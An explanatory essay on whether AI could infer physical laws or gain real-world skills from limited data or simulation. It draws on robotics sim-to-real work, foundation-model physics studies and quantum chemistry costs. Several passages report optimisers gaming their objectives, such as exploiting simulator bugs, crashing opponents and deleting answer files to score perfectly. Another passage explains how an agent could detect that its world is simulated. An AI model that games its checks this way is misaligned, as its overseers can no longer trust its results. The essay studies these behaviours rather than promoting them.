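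People settled these matters with experiments and observations made for the purpose, collecting data that a video of fruit would not happen to include. In 1798 Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls, the larger ones about 160 kilograms each, using a rod hung from a thin wire inside an enclosure that kept out draughts. Astronomers found that Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century more than Newton's theory predicts. (titotal gives 38, Urbain Le Verrier's 1859 estimate.) To check that the Sun bends starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, they had to photograph stars during an eclipse.

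### Short programs, shadows and the cost of a camera

The best of several replies to titotal was about simplicity. titotal had treated Newton's theory as the default, which an agent should give up only if evidence such as Mercury's orbit contradicts it. One commenter pointed out that Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same attraction between masses when gravity is weak, so observing that attraction favours neither. An agent might then prefer general relativity if it is simpler to state, and its central equation fits on one line for a mind familiar with curved geometry.

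titotal answered that Newton's equation takes fewer symbols, and that anyone simulating an apple in a room would use an even simpler rule with constant gravity. The commenter replied that this confuses the shortest description of a law with the fastest way to calculate its results. That is correct as an account of Solomonoff induction, which ignores running time. titotal then accepted that general relativity could count as simpler for someone who knew what Einstein knew about light, though not for someone with three pictures. The commenter, for their part, declined to defend the claim about three frames.

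Other readers looked for more information in the image. Shading reveals that the apple is round even in a single frame, shadows show where the light comes from, and drops of water on the skin bend the light. An AI might work out the laws of electricity and magnetism from the behaviour of light, and from there get to relativity, without using the fall. This is closer to the path physicists took. But an ordinary camera stores only three numbers per pixel, each the total light that passed through a coloured filter. Many different spectra give the same three numbers, so the image doesn't record the narrow dark spectral lines that helped physicists understand atoms.

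A bolder reply is that the existence of apples is itself evidence about physics. A universe with only Newton's mechanics could not contain real apples, because they depend on chemistry, which depends on quantum mechanics. A mind with enough computing power could work out which simple laws lead to apples, cameras and people who build AI, and give those laws more weight. This is close to Yudkowsky's reasoner, which simulates all possible universes with simple physics. He says this would require infinite computing power. A real machine would need a shortcut, and nobody has specified one.

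The inference also requires the apple to be real. titotal illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass, and revealed near the end that both were computer graphics. According to titotal, the programs that generated them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Besides the laws of physics, a program that reproduces the pixels has to specify a planet with apples on it, a camera, the direction the camera points and the way it turns light into numbers. One commenter argued that these "bridge rules" would take far more bits than the laws themselves. A program using the true laws could then be longer than one using uglier laws that are easier to connect to the picture. For example, "draw a red disc and move it 11 pixels further each time" needs no planet. Another reader thought that a megabyte would cover the bridge rules and that a gigabyte of video, which is much more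 than three frames, would probably be enough to find the right laws. Neither estimate was based on a measurement, and no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest program for a given set of data.

### What an agent inside a simulated world can learn

titotal's trick with the pictures applies directly to an agent inside a simulated world. Such an agent can measure its programmers' rules precisely, but it has no way to tell that they copied the strength of gravity from the Earth and made up the height of its jump because the game was more fun that way.

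A simulation's scenery can contain some facts about the real world. If an artist made a virtual stone from photographs of granite, its surface contains real information about granite. Some of titotal's critics argued similarly that somebody modelled the rendered apple on something and then chose to show it, and that both facts are clues about the outside world. Anyone who wants to hide the outside world from an AI therefore has to check the simulation's pictures and text as well as its code.

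The host hardware can leave traces too. Many games store positions as 32-bit numbers with 24 significant binary digits. In such a world, possible positions are about 0.001 millimetres apart at 10 metres from the centre and about 0.06 millimetres apart at 1,000 metres. An agent could notice that the gaps double each time the distance doubles, and conclude that its world runs on binary arithmetic. It would then know the number format, which many kinds of processor use, but nothing about the electrons inside them. To learn about those, it would need observations that vary with the physical state of the chip, such as timings or errors.

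Today's language models have already learned Newton's law, Einstein's equation and the measured value of G from human text, so they don't have to infer them from observation. A model connected to a video game still has this knowledge. The limits on inference matter for laws that nobody has discovered. Human text can't state those laws, but it does contain a huge number of measurements, some of which may depend on them. For example, the anomaly in Mercury's orbit had been in the astronomical literature for more than half a century when Einstein explained it. A better reasoner with the same tables might have explained it sooner. But if no existing measurement depends on an undiscovered law, even a better reasoner can't infer the law until someone makes a measurement that does.

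### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

Current systems can predict very well without finding the law behind their data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the movements of planets in 10 million solar systems simulated with Newton's laws. They gave it only the positions of the planets and their suns at regular intervals. The network had 109 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and was trained on a dataset of 20 billion tokens (the small units in which it reads data). Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would mean they accounted for all the variation).

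The researchers then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet. Its predictions for our own solar system were poor even after it had seen 1% of the correct answers, though a network that had learned Newton's mechanics should have found the task easy. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions on each of five samples of solar systems. It found five different formulas. None was close to Newton's, and three didn't include the distance between planet and sun. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

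The five formulas probably don't represent five theories that the network had learned. A formula search returns odd results whenever it has to fit bad predictions. The test was also somewhat unfair, because the force on a planet depends on the planet's own mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network had little chance of learning that mass from positions. But distance was in the data, and a formula that leaves it out is a poor law of gravity.

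In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had set up the network. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network started training with no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. Even after training, it had only a rough map of space. Liu and colleagues gave their own network plain numbers instead, and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. This network predicted orbits well, but it did so as Johannes Kepler had, by describing them as ellipses, which he did decades before Newton explained them. When the network was given 100 past positions, its internal activity encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the gravitational force less well (about 0.9).

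To get Newton's version, they cut the network's memory to the last two positions. No one can fit an ellipse of unknown shape to two points, but two points are enough for Newton's method. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration and Δt a short time step, then

$$r(t+\Delta t)\approx2r(t)-r(t-\Delta t)+a\,\Delta t^2.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends its path towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to compute something like the acceleration *a* to predict well, and this one encoded the force with an R² of about 0.999.

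The same kind of network can learn either to fit ellipses or to use Newton's description, but the researchers had to steer it towards Newton's. They knew that the next position depends only on the last two, and they knew to look for force inside the network. Their planets were also simpler than those of Vafa and colleagues, since every sun had the same mass. The network with the longer memory made better predictions, so someone selecting for accuracy alone would have chosen the one that fits ellipses. That network is accurate enough for pointing a telescope, but it would be of little use for steering a spacecraft, which leaves its ellipse as soon as the engine fires.

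### Withholding the discovery from a model

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has suggested a more direct test of whether an AI could find a law that its training data don't contain. The test, in the wording Willison quotes, is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915.

Zahavy argues in *LLMs can't jump* (2026) that today's language models could not have reached Einstein's theory of gravity from the data available to him. In 1911, physicists had almost no data that conflicted with Newton's theory. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that the mass which resists a push equals the mass on which gravity acts, as Newton's theory assumes. Mercury's orbit was the one known problem, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet. A system that only looks for patterns in data would have had no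 reason to replace Newton's theory. Einstein started instead from the idea that acceleration mimics gravity, then looked for equations consistent with it.

Zahavy calls this kind of step abduction, the invention of an explanation, as opposed to induction from many cases or deduction from known premises. He thinks a language model could plausibly have done the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions. It might even have saved Einstein some time. In 1913 Einstein and Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations, but dropped them because they wrongly believed the equations didn't reduce to Newton's law when gravity is weak. Einstein needed two more years to find the final version.

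This history gives Yudkowsky some support. Einstein needed very little new data, and a webcam can show the fact he started from, that light and heavy things fall at the same rate. But a webcam shows this to within a few per cent at best, and Einstein also had a century of work on electricity, magnetism and the speed of light, in which other people had already made the important observations. Zahavy's conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of such a step is harder to accept, because describing how one person made a discovery can't rule out that a machine might make it in another way.

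A strict version of Hassabis's proposal, sometimes called the Einstein test, would have experts secretly choose a past discovery and give an AI everything people knew before it, but nothing learned later. The AI could also request experiments, and the experts would supply the results of any that were possible at the time. This is a fair way to test a scientist, but it gives the AI much more to work with than three frames of video, since the AI can choose what to observe.

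Removing all later knowledge from a model's training data is difficult. Hla's project Machina Mirabilis (2026) trained a language model, GPT-1900, on about 22 billion tokens of pre-1900 text. According to the model card for a separate version, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version's training data included some later text, while the separate version, which has 3.29 billion parameters, started from a base model trained only on pre-1900 text. It was then trained for five passes on a collection of pre-1900 physics texts filtered for anachronisms.

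Another card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a version rewarded for reasoning about observations that nineteenth-century physics can't explain, such as radioactive decay and the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. It scored 0.58 on a physics evaluation, and a later version did better. These scores are hard to interpret as evidence of discovery, because the training picks out the observations that matter and presents them as a problem for the old physics, which is a large part of what physicists around 1900 had to work out for themselves. But the model is tiny by current standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what a large one could do.

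A bigger model of this kind won't settle Hassabis's question either. *Introducing talkie* presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, but by then general relativity was 15 years old and already covered in many books.

Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, reviewed what AI had contributed to physics by July 2026. They sort discoveries into new solutions, new equations, and new frameworks or principles, and they found AI examples of the first two but none of the third. They don't attribute this to a lack of creativity, and they cite two recent results in mathematics as evidence. In one, Anthropic's Fable model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem about polynomials. In their view, the harder skill is judging which of many new ideas deserve years of work,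 and physicists rarely write down how they do that.

Shalyt and colleagues also suggest testing whether AI systems can work out the hidden laws of artificial worlds. This would avoid contaminated text, because the designers can invent laws that appear in no book. If AI systems succeeded there but still found nothing new in real physics, Shalyt and colleagues think the obstacle might be that the remaining laws are too complicated or too hard to test. However, physics is easier in an artificial world because its designers can make sure that a simple law exists and that the available observations are enough to find it. Nobody can guarantee either for the undiscovered laws of real physics.

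## Skills learned in simulation and their transfer to real machines

Physical skills don't require an explicit theory of physics, so the difficulty of inferring physical laws from limited data is much less of an obstacle to learning them. Robots have learned to walk, fly and handle objects largely by practising in simulators, which is the strongest evidence that computation can lead to real physical capability. The amount of real-world data they needed varies a lot, and some of it is easy to overlook.

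### From the simulator to the robot

A policy is a program that turns sensor readings into motor commands. Engineers often train it by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which actions that lead to a high score become more likely. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual route from a simulator to a real machine. A gripper that has to lift a plastic cube can serve as an example.

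The engineers first build a simulation that includes whatever matters for the task, such as the gripper's shape, the cube's weight and the friction between them. Then they tune it to the real machine, for example by sending the same commands to the real and simulated grippers, recording how the joints move, and adjusting the simulation until the recordings nearly match.

Some differences between the simulation and the real robot always remain, so the engineers also randomise the simulated mass, friction and motor delay for each attempt, which is called domain randomisation. The policy starts with nearly random movements. The simulator computes what happens, a formula scores the result, and the training algorithm changes the policy slightly. Modern simulators do this for thousands of simulated robots at once, faster than real time. Once the simulated gripper lifts cubes reliably, the engineers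 connect the policy to the real gripper, measure where it goes wrong, correct the simulator and train again.

The corrections are necessary because of the reality gap. For the robot's movements, Aljalbout and colleagues define it as

$$G_{\text{dyn}}=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\big].$$

In this formula, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, a is an action, and T gives the probability of each possible next state. D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ, and the average is over the situations the real robot encounters. A second formula does the same for the robot's sensor readings.

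Many small things contribute to the gap between simulation and reality. A battery's voltage drops during fast movements, which weakens the motors when they have to work hardest. Metal arms bend slightly, gears have some play, and parts wear out. Manufacturers build filters into their motor controllers that customers often can't inspect, let alone simulate.

Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish all this from the performance gap, the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. An inaccurate simulator can still train a good policy if the task doesn't depend on the inaccuracies. They state the aim of transfer as minimizing the performance gap, but that can't be the whole aim, because a policy that fails completely in both simulation and reality has a gap of zero.

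### Why the random ranges have to cover reality

Suppose the cube weighs 90 grams and two fingers press on opposite sides of it, each with a force N. If μ is the coefficient of friction, the cube stays up as long as

$$2\mu N\ge mg,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{0.88}{2\mu}\ \text{newtons}.$$

If training varies the coefficient of friction, μ, between 0.4 and 1, a policy that always squeezes with 1.1 newtons never drops the cube in simulation. It will also hold any real cube of the same weight with μ above 0.4, even if nobody has measured that cube's friction. But if the real cube is wet and μ is 0.2, the gripper needs 2.2 newtons to hold it, so the cube falls.

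The engineers could extend the friction range down to 0.05, but the policy would then learn to squeeze with 8.8 newtons, which could damage soft objects such as raspberries. A policy with memory can do better by starting gently and squeezing harder when it senses slipping, but it will only learn this if some of its training cubes were slippery. Varying the friction also doesn't prepare a policy for changes in properties that stayed fixed during training, so a policy that has only held rigid cubes may fail with a sponge.

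### The Rubik's Cube hand

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI used randomisation about as extensively as anyone had at the time. Existing software computed which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy controlling the five-fingered robot hand only had to learn how to turn them without dropping the cube.

The training process chose its own ranges for the simulation's properties. It started with a single simulated environment based on measurements of the real hand. From time to time, the system picked one property, such as the size of the cube, and set it to the edge of its current range. If the policy's average score there was high enough, the system widened the range by a small step, and if the score was too low, it narrowed the range. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, which includes the Earth's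 9.8 but not the Moon's 1.6, and the cube's mass varied from 36 to 158 grams.

The policy accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated practice over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 machines with 32 processor cores each.

The team measured the effect of the ranges on an easier task, turning a block to a series of requested positions, with a maximum of 50 in a row:

| How the ranges were chosen | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
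|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The simulated scores are almost the same, so no one could have told from them that the first policy was nearly useless on the real robot. Each real figure comes from just ten trials, but the differences are large. The hand-chosen ranges had also worked before. An older policy trained with them had averaged 18.8 successes on the robot, but the same policy averaged only 4.0 after the team modified the robot hand.

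A separate network worked out the cube's position from three cameras. It trained only on computer-drawn images, with random changes to the lighting, materials and camera angles. When trained without those changes, it misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4 degrees in simulation and by 129 degrees in reality. Two orientations picked at random differ by 126.5 degrees on average, so its estimates for the real cube were no better than random guesses. When trained with the changes, its errors were 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 in reality.

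For the final test, the team used one fixed scramble that takes 43 successful moves to solve, 26 of them face turns and the rest flips of the whole cube. In ten trials with a cube that had built-in sensors to report the angles of its faces, the best policy got at least halfway six times and finished twice. When the cameras had to supply those angles too, it got halfway twice and never finished. OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik’s Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gives the 60% and 20% success rates without connecting them to the sensors. According to the announcement, the team had solved the cube in simulation by July 2017 but didn't do it with a real hand until 2019.

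Neither network trained on real images or real attempts. But Akkaya and colleagues had adjusted the simulated hand using recordings of the real hand's joint movements, which they found improved performance significantly. They made only a rough attempt to match the simulated cube to the real one, and relied on randomly varied simulation settings to cover the remaining differences.

The policy also learned about its surroundings while it worked. In simulated tests, it eventually took about four seconds to flip the cube, 1.6 seconds less than on its first flip, and it slowed down again when the researchers wiped its memory. A second network could predict from that memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average with over 80% accuracy. For the cube's mass, the accuracy was only 50 to 60%, where 50% is chance. The memory apparently stored the cube's size but little about its mass because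 size affects how hard it is to turn a face and mass hardly does.

The team also put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together and poked the cube with a plush giraffe. None of these conditions had appeared in training, but the policy still completed several moves each time. This doesn't quite contradict the point about ranges, because a training range can cover pokes from a toy it doesn't contain if it includes pushes with a similar effect. The team had added random disturbances during training to stand in for whatever they had failed to model.

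### The Swift racing drone

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) relied on accurate measurement instead. Their drone, Swift, raced human champions over three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. It used only its own camera, motion sensors and computer, plus a map of the track.

The simulator was unusually accurate before the main experiment began. The researchers had fitted its model of air resistance to recorded flights on the race track, modelled how the battery's voltage drops, and used logs from the drone's low-level controller to predict individual motor commands to within 1%. They trained the first policy for 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. They did not randomly vary the drone's physical properties.

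They then flew the real drone three times, for about 50 seconds in total, while external cameras recorded its true position. This showed them two kinds of error. The drone's estimate of its own position drifted in a partly random way, because fast flight blurs the camera image. Its acceleration differed from the simulated value in a way that was mostly repeatable. For the second error, the researchers used a simple correction:

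$$a_{\text{corrected}}=a_{\text{sim}}+\text{average error at the five most similar recorded moments}.$$

The record contained 800 to 1,000 such moments. After another 20 million training steps in the corrected simulator, the policy was ready to race.

Swift won 15 of 25 drone races against three champions, winning most of its races against each one. Its best time was half a second faster than any of theirs. Eight of its ten losses involved a collision with a gate or the other drone. Swift reacted within 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, an advantage that has little to do with simulation. It also couldn't recover from a crash, and a change in the lighting could have made it fail.

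The 50 seconds of flight are impressive, but they were in addition to the flight data in the original simulator. Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with three other methods, one of which used domain randomisation. None of the others completed a lap once the researchers added realistic air resistance or sensor errors. This comparison is weaker evidence than the races because it took place in simulation, with errors modelled on Swift's own flights. The other methods did better when given the same model of the sensor errors, but only Swift finished reliably.

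The two projects probably needed different approaches because a drone is easier to model accurately than a Rubik's Cube. A few equations describe a drone quite well, and the researchers could measure most of the numbers in them. A Rubik's Cube has 26 outer pieces that rub, catch and flex against each other, and measuring those interactions would have been much harder than varying them in simulation.

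### Humanoid robots in 2026

Researchers have recently used simulation to train humanoid robots to walk to an object and pick it up. *FetchMan* (2026) describes a policy for the G1 humanoid that completed this kind of task in 73.3% of attempts on the real robot, using only cameras on the robot's head and wrist. The policy worked in rooms that were new to it, and the researchers used no real-world data "at any stage". *Zero-HLM* (2026) also claims that its humanoid was trained without real robot data.

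That is true of the robot's own training, but its vision system used DINOv3, a network that Meta had already trained on more than a billion real photographs. When *FetchMan* replaced DINOv3 with SigLIP, another network trained on real images, success in simulation fell from 67% to 42%, and the real robot never completed the full task with SigLIP. The researchers think DINOv3 is better at capturing shapes, which change less than colours and textures between a simulator and a real room. So real photographs helped, but how the network had learned from them also mattered a lot.

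The successful policy specified how far each joint should move from its current position. A version that instead specified a target position for each joint also never completed the full task on the real robot, though this difference looks even more like a technicality.

These policies are also narrower than videos of them might suggest. *REFINE-DP* (2026) points out that researchers usually tune such a policy for one task, which makes it hard to build long sequences of walking and handling. For example, a policy tuned to fetch a cup may not be able to rinse it and put it away, as a person usually can.

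### Moves that work only in the simulator

A training algorithm cannot distinguish a clever use of physics from a mistake in the simulator. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who use digital evolution. In this method, a program randomly changes designs, keeps the best-scoring ones, and repeats. In many of the stories, the winning design exploited an error.

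In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures to swim. Some of them discovered that they could reach absurd speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. His simulator used the Euler method, which works out the next moment from the current position and speed. A weight on a spring shows why this can create energy from nothing. If x is its position, v its speed, ω its rate of oscillation and Δt the time step, the method computes

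$$x'=x+v\,\Delta t,\qquad v'=v-\omega^2x\,\Delta t.$$

The weight's energy is proportional to v² + ω²x², and after one step it becomes

$$v'^2+\omega^2x'^2=(1+\omega^2\Delta t^2)(v^2+\omega^2x^2).$$

Unlike a real spring, this simulated spring gains energy by itself at every step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the gain is 0.01% per step and hardly matters. If the spring oscillates ten times faster, the gain is 1% per step, and after 100 steps its energy is 2.7 times what it was at the start. Fast twitching therefore worked very well in Sims's simulator.

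Robert Feldt's program searched for gentle ways to stop aircraft on a carrier. It found landings with forces so large that the number overflowed and the computer recorded a zero, which counted as perfectly gentle. Another group looked for stable arrangements of carbon atoms and got a design with all the atoms at the same point. This broke the laws of physics, but the physicists' model allowed it.

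In the best-known case, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*) used reinforcement learning to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to build shelters, the seekers learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders then learned to move the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers expected no further strategies, but after 380 million games the seekers began to move a box next to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

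The seekers could move a box while standing on it because the game let an agent push itself along whether or not it was touching the ground. If the agent held on to the box beneath it, the box came along too. A real robot on a real box has nothing outside the box to push against. When it pulls the box forwards, the box pulls it backwards equally hard. It could perhaps shuffle the box along by jerking its body and using the friction between the box and the floor, but it couldn't glide. The seekers had learned to use a rule that Baker and colleagues had written into the game, and a robot with the same policy would only stand on its box and pull at it.

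The same reasoning applies to the swimmers and to any other impossible move. We can write a policy's simulated score as its real score plus an error:

$$J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)=J_{\text{real}}(\pi)+e(\pi).$$

Training selects the policy with the highest score in simulation, whether that score comes from real skill or from errors in the simulator. A longer search has more chances to find a rare policy whose score is hugely inflated by such errors. A more powerful optimiser therefore makes an imperfect simulator less reliable, and if nobody checks the results on a real machine, the policies it produces may get worse at the real task while their simulated scores improve.

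The stories do support concerns about what a powerful search might find. In hide-and-seek, the designers knew every rule but didn't foresee their consequences. Lehman and colleagues selected their stories from 90 submissions, which researchers presumably sent in because they were surprising, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often such surprises happen. But the searches did find loopholes in many different kinds of software.

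Some of those loopholes had effects outside the simulated world. In a 1997 student competition, programs played five-in-a-row on an endless board. One evolved player made a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory expanding their stored boards to include it, and crashed. In another project, which used evolution to repair a program, an evolved version deleted the files containing the correct answers, after which every candidate got a perfect score. The loopholes were in real software, so the crashes and deletions were real. When a search runs directly on a physical device, as in experiments that evolved circuits on real chips, any trick it finds works on that device.

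### Simulators learned from video

World models are useful for things like friction and cloth, which are hard to describe with equations. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Assran and colleagues at Meta trained one on more than a million hours of Internet video, then on less than 62 hours of video from robot arms, together with the arms' movements. To have an arm pick up a cup, researchers give the system a picture of the desired result. The system tries out many movements in the model, chooses the one whose predicted outcome is most like the picture, makes the first part of that movement, and plans again. It worked on real arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, and moved a cup to the right place in about 80% of attempts.

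In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap used a world model for practice as well as planning. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned the video game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then improved by practising entirely inside its own model of the game. It was the first agent to obtain diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 actions, without playing the game during training, though it succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts. The same method could work for a robot, but it would need recordings of the real world because Minecraft's physics is unrealistic (trees stay up when their trunks are removed, for example).

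Google DeepMind's Genie 3, also from 2025, generates a world from a written description and lets a person or an agent move around in it for a few minutes. Its worlds look convincing, but that doesn't prove it has learned physics.

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang et al., 2024) tested this assumption with videos of simple shapes moving according to known laws. The models predicted the motion almost perfectly when speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos. Outside that range the errors were much larger, and neither bigger models nor more videos fixed the problem. The models seemed to copy the most similar training example, with colour mattering more than shape. A model trained only on red balls and blue squares might turn a blue ball into a blue square.

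For Physics-IQ, a test of video models, Motamed and colleagues (2025) filmed 66 real scenarios involving events such as falls, collisions and pouring. They filmed each scenario twice from three angles and asked the models to continue the films. A perfect score meant that a model's continuation was as close to the real film as the second take was. The best model scored less than a third of that, and the realism of a model's videos did not predict its score. The models in both studies date from around 2024, and later ones may well do better. The results are consistent with those of Vafa and colleagues, whose network predicted orbits almost perfectly but gave poor estimates of the forces behind them.

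A training algorithm can exploit the errors of a learned model just as it exploits bugs in a hand-written one. For a robot, this matters mainly when practice leads to situations missing from the recordings the model learned from, where the errors are likely to be largest. For example, sixty-two hours of robot video can be enough for moving cups around a table but contain very little about what happens when a robot arm throws one.

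### Measurements and a body

Every skill in these examples that worked on a real machine depended on measurements of the real world, taken from the joints of a robot hand, the flight of a drone, or other people's photographs and videos. A program without such data could vary the simulation's settings as widely as possible, in the hope that reality would fall somewhere in the range. But Akkaya and colleagues found that the wider they made a fixed range, the longer a policy took to learn. They suspected that if the task was hard enough and the ranges wide enough, the policy would never start learning.

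Today's language models could avoid that problem by writing a reasonable simulator from what they have read. But they can't learn from a textbook how much play there is in the third joint of a particular robot, or how its motors behave when the battery is old. Someone has to measure these properties, or the robot has to learn them by moving.

The policy also needs the robot. Without a hand attached, the Rubik's Cube policy only produces 20 numbers, one for each joint it controls, 12.5 times a second. The hand also limits what the policy can do. The team had to limit the force of the hand's motors to keep it from damaging itself, and redesign parts of it because the tendons kept wearing out. According to OpenAI, the hand had existed for 15 years, but no software had been able to use it this well. Practice in simulation can add a lot to what a program can do in the real world when capable machines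 already exist and the program has access to them.

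## How far calculation can replace experiment

A robot policy needs measurements partly because gearboxes wear differently. Molecules look better suited to pure calculation because all electrons are identical, and physicists have known the equation that governs them in ordinary matter, Schrödinger's equation, since 1926. Any current language model can reproduce this equation. A model that could also solve it for any arrangement of atoms might design a drug, a battery or a microscopic machine that worked the first time somebody built it.

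titotal, the physicist who answered Yudkowsky about the falling apple, examined this hope in a second essay in 2023. An AI has a limited amount of computing time, and titotal argues that most of the useful calculations are far too long to do exactly.

### Fifty particles

An electron has a property called spin, which can point up or down. Recording how fifty coins lie on a table takes fifty entries, one per coin. Fifty spins take many more, because quantum mechanics assigns a number, called an amplitude, to every pattern that the whole group could form. In general, fifty separate descriptions of the spins don't contain enough information to recover those amplitudes. For n two-state particles there are 2ⁿ of them:

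$$2^{10}=1{,}024,\qquad 2^{50}\approx1.1\times10^{15},\qquad 2^{300}\approx2\times10^{90}.$$

Storing the general quantum state of fifty two-state particles takes 18 million gigabytes at 16 bytes per amplitude, and each additional particle doubles that. For three hundred particles, the state has more amplitudes than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Electrons in a solid also have positions. If we divide space into K points in each direction, N electrons need about K³ᴺ amplitudes. Table salt has 28 electrons for each pair of sodium and chlorine atoms, so even a coarse grid with K = 10 needs 10⁸⁴ amplitudes, more than any computer could store. titotal next considers titanium dioxide, a white pigment, and estimates about 10³⁰⁰⁰ amplitudes for a repeating unit with 1,000 electrons. The unit has only 76 electrons in the pigment's most common form, but the same grid would still need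 10²²⁸ amplitudes, which is also too many to store.

These figures apply to writing out a general quantum state, and many questions about matter don't require one. For a helium atom, which has two electrons, physicists can calculate the lowest energy to many decimal places and work out how large the remaining error could be, without checking against a measurement. In larger systems, they can often ignore most of the possible patterns. One of titotal's readers made a similar point about finding the shortest route through a list of cities. Nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly, but particular cases can be easy. In the essay, titotal calls the hard tasks "incomputable" to mean that they would take too long, although in mathematics the word means that no algorithm can do them.

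A quantum computer could represent fifty spins with fifty qubits. titotal expects such machines to eventually help with some chemistry problems, though they speed up only certain kinds of calculation.

### The band gap

titotal's main example is the band gap. Electrons in a crystal can have energies only within certain bands, and in many materials a forbidden range separates the highest band that electrons fill from the next one up. The band gap is the width of that range. Physicists measure it in electronvolts (eV), where one electronvolt is the energy that one electron gains across one volt. The gap determines which light a solar cell absorbs and what colour an LED gives off, and transistors depend on it too. A material with a gap of 2.7 eV, for example, can make a blue LED.

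titotal asks how long it would take to calculate the gap of an arbitrary new crystal to within 1%. An exact solution is out of the question, so physicists use approximations. The most popular is density functional theory (DFT), which replaces the joint description of all the electrons with their density, the average number of electrons at each point in space. On the coarse grid, salt then needs 1,000 numbers instead of 10⁸⁴. But the theory includes a term for how the electrons affect one another, and nobody knows an exact formula for it that a computer could use.

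The simplest way to fill in this term is the local density approximation (LDA), which treats the electrons around each point as if they belonged to a uniform cloud. A more accurate method, called GW after two symbols in its equations, calculates how the other electrons rearrange themselves when one arrives or leaves. The time for an LDA calculation grows roughly as N³ and for GW as N⁴. titotal supposes that LDA takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer and that the two methods differ only in these powers:

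| Electrons | LDA | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

LDA often gets band gaps wrong by a factor of two or more, usually making them too small. If it halved the gap of the blue LED, it would predict infrared light. GW is much more accurate. In a comparison from 2006 that titotal reproduces, a quick version of GW still missed some gaps by 20% or more. The full version occasionally matched experiment, but it was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. Part of the error for diamond arises because the calculation holds the atoms still, while in a real diamond their vibrations narrow the gap by several per cent.

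Methods have improved since 2006, so these errors are a poor guide to what is possible now. They better support titotal's other point, that physicists check a method against known measurements before they trust it on anything new. Physicists can't tell from a list of calculated gaps which ones are accurate. They found out that LDA makes gaps too small by comparing its results with real crystals, and for a new crystal they choose a method that has done well on similar ones. They can't just choose the most computationally demanding method they can run, because a simpler approximation sometimes has two errors that cancel, and a more demanding one may remove only one of them.

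### What AlphaFold did without the equations

A reader objected that the same argument would have ruled out AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Simulating every atom as a protein folds takes too much computation for most proteins, and the underlying quantum equations are as impractical to solve as those for a crystal. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them, without solving those equations. Critics used to tell Yudkowsky that even a superintelligence might not be able to predict protein structures.

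AlphaFold learned from examples instead. DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 protein structures that researchers had worked out in laboratories since the 1970s, mostly by scattering X-rays off protein crystals. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* attributes the program's strength to this narrow, specialised dataset.

AlphaFold 2 also compares each protein with its evolutionary relatives. If a change at position 30 in the chain tends to accompany a change at position 85, the two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because changing only one would spoil the fit. These relatives are a second large body of test results, because organisms whose proteins folded badly tended to die out and the sequences that worked survived.

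AlphaFold shows that a problem can be solved even when its exact equations are too hard to compute. So titotal's numbers can't show that band gaps will always be difficult to predict, and titotal accepts that machine learning might help. But AlphaFold is not evidence that a program can find a way around the equations without relevant data, because it succeeded in a field where people had been collecting protein structures for half a century.

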